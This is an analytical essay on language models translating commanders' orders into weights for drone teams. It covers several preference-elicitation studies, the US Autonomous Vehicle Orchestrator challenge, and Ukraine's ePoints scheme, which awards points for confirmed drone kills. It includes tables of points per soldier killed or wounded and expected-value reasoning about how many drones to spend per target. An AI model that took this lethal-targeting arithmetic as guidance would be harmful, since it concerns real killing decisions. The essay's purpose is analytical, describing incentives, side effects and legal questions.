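No published study appears to compare the weights that a language model writes for a drone team with those of the commander who gave the order. The closest test is a civilian one, *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025). Participants described what they wanted from a flight, a pair of headphones or a university exam timetable, and then ranked 11 to 16 of the most relevant options. A language model read the description and wrote weights, and software found the option with the highest weighted sum. The model then examined that option and revised the weights, for up to 25 rounds. The researchers checked where the final choice stood in the participant's own ranking.

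The method worked well when a weighted sum could represent the person's preferences. The original request for headphones included strict requirements, such as a maximum price. When Jovine and colleagues removed these requirements, the choices improved significantly. To measure how well weighted sums suited each version of the request, they drew 10,000 random sets of weights. The share that selected one of the person's ranked options rose from 5.5% with the strict requirements to 24.4% without them. An order to keep a relay safe may also be a strict requirement that a model shouldn't turn into a weight.

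They also tested a version without weights, in which the language model compared small groups of options and then chose among the winners. It performed about equally well with and without the strict requirements. For a drone team, this version would need another program to generate the plans, and the commander would have no weights to inspect.

Four other people read each description and chose an option. The best came very close to the original person's preferences, but many picked something outside that person's ranked list. Four readers is a small sample, and each ranking came from one person, but some of the disagreement probably comes from the descriptions rather than the language model. A staff officer who read the bridge order might also choose a different $w$ from the commander's.

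In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), GPT-4o and Mistral Large turned people's stated preferences into weights for a mobile robot. Participants rated the explanations of the weights, but the robot didn't act on the weights during the user study. Because a poor weight can have a convincing explanation, the ratings don't establish whether the weights were good.

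*QuickLAP* (2025) measures the error in the weights. Twelve expert users corrected a robot arm by speaking and by moving it with a controller, and the software inferred weights from both. However, the researchers had first shown the users which path to aim for, so the true weights reflected the researchers' priorities rather than the users', as in many of the earlier experiments.

For drones, a researcher could ask the commander whether to accept the trade at each breakpoint. For the bridge order, the researcher would ask whether to give up 15 minutes of watching in exchange for a junction. The model's $w$ is consistent with the answer if $w$ is on the side of 15 that the answer implies.

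*OrbitTAMP* (2026) describes another kind of test, for spacecraft that have to approach each other. The researchers start with a complete specification, including limits and preferences, and use templates to turn it into a command. They then check whether the language model recovers the specification from the command. Because the right answer is known exactly, this is a good test of whether the model correctly extracts what an order contains. It can't test how the model fills gaps in an order, because the answer comes from the specification and not from a commander.

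### Rewording the same order

A researcher can check whether a system produces the same plan when someone rewords the order, even without knowing the right weights. *MobiAgent* (2026) tested this with a household robot, using three wordings for each of four tasks. A comparison planner divided one task, throwing away rubbish, into 6, 12 or 3 steps depending on the wording. *MobiAgent*'s planner, using the same language model (GPT-5.4), produced 12 steps each time. The longest and shortest plans for each task differed by an average of 3.25 steps with the comparison planner and 1 step with *MobiAgent*'s.

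The difference arose because *MobiAgent* builds its plans from a fixed set of skills. A drone planner could similarly restrict the language model to a fixed list of tasks and priority levels. But the number of steps is only a rough measure, because plans can differ in length and still have the same result, or put different tasks first despite having the same number of steps.

None of the drone-team tests described here checked whether rewording an order changes the allocation, though this would be easy to add. "Bridge first, don't lose the relay, junctions if there's time" should produce the same plan as the original order, but if $w$ rises from 14 to 16 with the new wording, the drone abandons the bridge.

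### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge

The US military is paying companies to build this kind of interface. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge on 13 January 2026 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. DIU (2026) offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's voice, text or touch input into instructions for a fleet of uncrewed vehicles. The warfare group's director, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, asked for "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". Companies advance through increasingly difficult sprints and drop out if they fail one.

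Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* gives two sample orders from the guidance for companies. One places five craft in a formation, which leaves little to interpret. The other tells vehicles to hold position, save battery and wait for more orders unless a threat crosses a named line. The trigger is clear, but the order doesn't specify how much battery to save or how much to use for watching the line.

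The software also has to work over an intermittent connection, and may eventually have to run without the cloud. This favours small local models and makes it harder to ask the commander to resolve ambiguities. The software would have to ask how much risk is acceptable for the relay before launch, while the commander can still answer. The guidance also requires a realistic display of whether the operator can reach the vehicles, to prevent "false assumptions of control".

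In February, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI had partnered with two of the selected companies. According to unnamed sources, OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would have no role in operating the swarm or targeting. That boundary is clear for an order like "land", but if the instructions include priorities, the translation can affect which task a drone does first, even though another program allocates the tasks.

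Under the guidance, the sprints were to follow one another over about six months. On 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch, the Department of War announced that it had advanced the programme. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the evaluation focused on software that works with many types of vehicle and lets operators task, manage and understand them. The report names no winners, and the department will publish the results only when the challenge is complete, so there are no public figures yet on how accurately the competing systems translate a commander's priorities.

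## Ukraine's points system for drone units

Under Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus programme, also called ePoints, military units earn points for hits they can prove on video and spend the points on equipment. The government already expresses its priorities as numbers in this way, but it uses them to influence people, whereas the software sought in the American challenge would turn an officer's order into instructions for machines.

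People decide which drone attacks which target, so the programme shows how crews and commanders respond to a score, not how an optimiser would.

### From a video to new drones

Ukraine's cabinet agrees the point values, according to The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025). Units choose targets within their orders, attack them and upload the footage to DELTA, the armed forces' battlefield software. Specialists at Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency, check each claim for points. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports that a claim needs at least two supporting videos.

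The unit spends its points in an online shop, Brave1 Market. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *How the military can obtain equipment through DOT-Chain Defence* gives an average delivery time of 10 days and describes the equipment as a supplement to central supply.

Barker (2025), in *Ukraine has gamified its war effort*, lists these values from October 2025:

| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Soldier wounded, killed | 8, 12 |
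| Drone pilot wounded, killed | 15, 25 |
| Soldier captured with the help of a drone | 120 |
| Tank damaged, destroyed | 20, 40 |
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | up to 70 |

Destroying a tank earned 3.3 times as many points as killing a soldier, and taking a prisoner earned ten times as many. If a crew is certain to kill a soldier by attacking and earns nothing for a failed capture, trying to capture him earns more points on average when the chance of success is above one in ten. The reward for prisoners is high because Ukraine exchanges them for captured Ukrainians.

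The shop's prices also set the cost of replacing a lost drone. In June 2025, a basic attack drone cost 1.3 points and a Vampire, a heavy drone that carries large explosives, cost 43. Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone regiment, told Barker that Ukraine needs at least two attack drones for every Russian infantryman. Two basic drones cost 2.6 points, more than the 2 points the programme originally awarded for a kill. A reward of 12 points is enough to buy nine. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister who helped devise the programme, told The Guardian that the programme was becoming "kind of a self-reinforcing cycle".

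### Five corrections to the weights

Barker gives the date of the first change below, and *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026) describes the others.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Killing a soldier earns 6 points instead of 2 |
| September 2025 | Points for hitting soldiers double, to 12 for a kill |
| March 2026 | A multiplier rewards new ways of using uncrewed systems |
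| April 2026 | Killing a drone operator earns twice as much as killing an infantryman |
| 4 December 2026 | Short-range air defence units earn five times the usual points for hitting jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 attack drones |

The increase to 12 more likely came in September 2025 than in May, the date Barker gives. The BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* still gave the value as 6 in July, and Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*, an official account, dates the doubling to September.

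The points for infantry rose after Russia changed its tactics. Brave1's chief executive, Andrii Hrytseniuk, told The Washington Post that Russia had pulled its equipment back because drones were destroying it so quickly, and had turned to small groups of infantry. If a tank was worth 40 points throughout, its value fell from 20 soldiers to 3.3. The drones' success against tanks had helped make the old ratio outdated.

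Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators* explains that Ukraine raised the reward in April because killing an operator before launch stops the drone from flying. However, Barker's figures from the previous October show that killing an operator already earned slightly more than twice as many points as killing an infantryman. The current values are classified, so outsiders can't tell how much they changed in April.

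The December change had a different cause. According to Ukrinform's *Військові отримуватимуть бали за ураження й знищення реактивних «Шахедів»* (2026), the defence ministry said that at first only aircraft could shoot down jet drones effectively. Ukraine now has fast interceptor drones and autonomous turrets that can do it, and the ministry wants units to use them.

This reward therefore seems to combine a target's importance with its difficulty. If a crew is a fifth as likely to hit a jet drone as an ordinary one, awarding five times the points makes the expected reward the same for both. In a planner's formula, difficulty belongs in the probability of success, and the value should measure only the harm prevented. A government that wants crews to learn a new weapon has a reason to award extra points, but the points then no longer show what the target is worth.

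Other revisions filled gaps in the list. In September 2025, the government added supply runs by ground robots, as dev.ua's *The government has expanded the "Drone Army.Bonus" program* reports. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Updated e-Points system* announced points for snipers, mobile air-defence teams and army aviation in March 2026. A pilot known as Red described another gap to Barker. His team had burned a log raft, used for crossing rivers, after another team hit the armoured vehicle towing it, even though there were "no points for rafts".

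### Why the hit counts can't show what the points did

The official totals for 2025 are in the title of ArmyInform's *Nearly 820,000 Targets Hit and 240,000 Russians Eliminated* (2026). In *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*, Averre (2026) reports that the ministry counted about 105,800 drone hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October. The 2026 total had passed 2 million by 19 November.

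Fedorov told Time's *War Games* that after one increase in the infantry reward "the kill count doubled in a month". But Digital State UA reports more than 18,000 soldiers eliminated in September 2025, twice the number in October 2024, so the doubling took up to eleven months. The Guardian describes the 18,000 as killed or wounded.

Several other things changed in those months. The Guardian reports that the number of drone units in the competition rose from 95 in August 2025 to 400 by early November. But Fedorov had told the BBC in July that 90–95% of fighting units were taking part, so it's unclear how many of the 400 were new. Russia was also sending more infantry forward in small groups, and its losses tend to rise in autumn and winter, when there is less foliage to hide in, according to The Washington Post. Units also had more drones. Brave1 Market delivered around 500,000 drones, ground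 robots and electronic systems in its first year, according to Laichter.

The points system also affects the number of recorded hits, because a unit has to upload a video to earn points. The total now includes some hits that crews would not have recorded before. Averre explains that a hit means the drone struck its target, not necessarily that it destroyed it.

The ministry could use its data to check whether the same units shifted towards targets whose points had risen and away from those whose points hadn't, which would be better than comparing totals. This comparison would still have a problem, because the government raised the infantry reward when Russian infantry became more common, and units would probably have hit more infantry without the increase.

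### Several drones for one soldier

Some of the clearest evidence of side effects is that teams compete for the same target. Red told Barker that when a Russian vehicle appears, "there's basically a line of drones waiting to strike it". *Inside the Deadly Game of Drone Warfare* describes several teams launching drones at the same two soldiers and competing for the kill.

Sending more than one drone at a target can make sense. Suppose each drone costs 1.3 points and has an even chance of hitting a soldier worth 12. The first adds 6 expected points, the second 3, the third 1.5 and the fourth 0.75, so the army should send three. But if rival units launch at the same time and each is equally likely to get the credit, a fourth unit can expect about 2.8 points, and even a ninth can expect more than its drone costs. Most of what the later units expect to earn would otherwise have gone to the others.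 The difference reward, which credits each drone only with what it adds, would remove this incentive, but verifying it would be much harder than watching a video.

A drone commander known as Stun told Barker that units had quarrelled in chats over who had hit a vehicle first. A soldier named Dymytro complained to the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits. He also described units attacking already disabled vehicles to earn more points, much like the StarCraft teams that let enemy shields recover and then damaged them again. A second strike on a disabled tank isn't always wasteful, though, since Russia might otherwise recover and repair it.

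These are individual accounts, and no published figures show how often such things happen. In *Gamified War in Ukraine*, Al-Majdalani (2026) warns that units may chase high-scoring targets and waste munitions on duplicate kills, but argues from general principles and doesn't measure either effect.

### Infantry at the front or trucks in the rear

The most serious criticism is that the points drew drones away from more important targets. In early 2026, Ryan O'Leary, an American who had commanded a company in Ukraine's 59th brigade, argued that the command had given units false incentives by awarding points for infantry. He said crews attacked infantry because it looked impressive on video and produced good statistics, while Russian supplies 10 to 40 km behind the front got through. Gusiev's *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering* summarises the dispute.

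Oleksandr Karpyuk, a reconnaissance officer in the same brigade, thought O'Leary was essentially right but also blamed changed conditions. Russia now jams the video frequencies that most Ukrainian attack drones use, so those drones can't reach the rear. It also shoots down reconnaissance drones within 15 to 20 minutes. No number of points for trucks would have helped crews whose drones couldn't reach them.

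Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, replied that his units work for corps commanders, all of whom ask for strikes on infantry. He put the average depth of a hit at just 1.44 km. Infantry made up 39% of his forces' targets, against a planned 30%. Setting the points for infantry too high could explain the excess, but the corps commanders' requests could explain it equally well.

The share of soldiers among reported hits fell from about 29% in 2025 to about 16% in 2026, so the national totals don't suggest a growing focus on infantry. For 2026, Averre gives more than 320,000 soldiers killed or seriously injured. The ministry may have changed what it counts, however, and a lower share of infantry doesn't mean that more of the other targets were deep in the rear.

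Later revisions moved in the direction O'Leary wanted. Stepanenko, of the Institute for the Study of War, explains in a report reposted by Low (2026) that soldiers could previously focus on the infantry and tanks in front of them, but the points now encourage them to attack barracks, rear infrastructure and trucks more than 100 km away. She considers this one of several reasons for Ukraine's recent momentum, along with new drones and better planning.

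Al-Majdalani also worries about work that is hard to score, such as reconnaissance, repair and resupply. The programme now awards points to reconnaissance units that mark targets for another unit's drone, and to units that carry supplies with ground robots. But a crew that watches a road all day and sees nobody use it apparently earns nothing, although a commander may need to know that the road is empty. None of the reported rewards covers repair.

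### Who gets the next drone

A system that gives equipment to successful units can leave other units with less. Petrov reports in *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement* that units earned 914,101 points in May. The top two, a special operations centre of the Security Service and the Madyar's Birds brigade, earned 18% of the total. More than 400 units receive equipment through the market. The top units may be larger, more skilled or in heavier fighting, so their share alone doesn't show that the distribution is wrong.

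A platoon commander gave the state-backed outlet United24 Media a good argument against sharing drones equally: equal distribution couldn't keep up with demand as fighting intensified (*Ukraine's new point-based rewards system for drone operators*). His brigade was sceptical of the points system at first, but received more equipment faster under it.

Past points, however, are only a rough guide to what matters in allocating the next drone, which is how much each unit would achieve with it. A soldier told The Kyiv Independent that his unit couldn't see anything beyond 5 km because it lacked reconnaissance drones. He wasn't discussing the points system, but a unit in that position would struggle to earn points for distant targets, even if one good reconnaissance drone would make a large difference. Central supply can correct for this if it favours such units.

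The programme's defenders also point to its data. Fedorov told The Guardian that the uploads show which targets units hit, how far those targets were from the front and which drones worked. Units seek out those doing well on the leaderboard to learn from them. The government can change priorities for hundreds of units by changing a point value, while each commander still chooses equipment that suits the crews. Some commanders told Barker that the drones arrived too slowly, but this was a problem with delivery rather than the points system.

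Commanders also deny that points override orders. Fedorenko told The Guardian that his regiment sometimes has orders to destroy low-scoring targets to support a short-term goal, and that it puts the task first. Another commander, Andriy Poltoratskyi, said that competition is strong but stops as soon as the Russians attack. Commanders have an obvious reason to describe their units this way. If they are right, orders rank strictly above points, which affect only the choices that orders leave open. That would explain why a badly set point value does less damage here than in a planner with no other instructions.

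### Putting points on deaths

Dymytro also told the BBC that the system came from a habit of turning everything into profit, "even our own damned death". When Barker asked whether the competition was dehumanising, Fedorov replied that the inhumane thing was to start a full-scale war. His reply addresses who is responsible for the war, but not what the points may do to the soldiers who earn them. Another reply is that armies already decide which deaths matter most when they assign targets, and the points only make those decisions explicit.

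The legal position depends on the purpose of the rule against bounties. The British military manual prohibits rewards for killing or wounding enemies in general, but allows them for capturing enemies unharmed. Ronald Alcala, a US Army law professor, concludes in the Lieber Institute's *Gamifying War* (2026) that the Ukrainian programme appears lawful, because it rewards attacks that the law already permits and doesn't deny enemy soldiers their protections. He still advises caution, since a reward could influence how soldiers interpret an ambiguous situation.

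Under the October 2025 values, wounding a soldier earned 8 points and killing one earned 12, so a crew could gain by striking a wounded man again. The law forbids attacking someone whose wounds have left him unable to defend himself. Hrytseniuk later gave Petrov a single figure of 12 points for a casualty. If wounding and killing now earn the same, crews no longer have that incentive. The 120 points for a prisoner give crews a strong reason to accept a surrender.

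Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski, two US Army lawyers, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025) that the videos could help enforce the law because investigators can review each strike. But they note that units may be free to withhold footage of a questionable attack, and that points could encourage reckless ones. Requiring units to upload every strike, including those that earn nothing, would make it harder to hide an unlawful attack. It would also give the ministry the data on misses that it needs to work out how often each type of drone succeeds.
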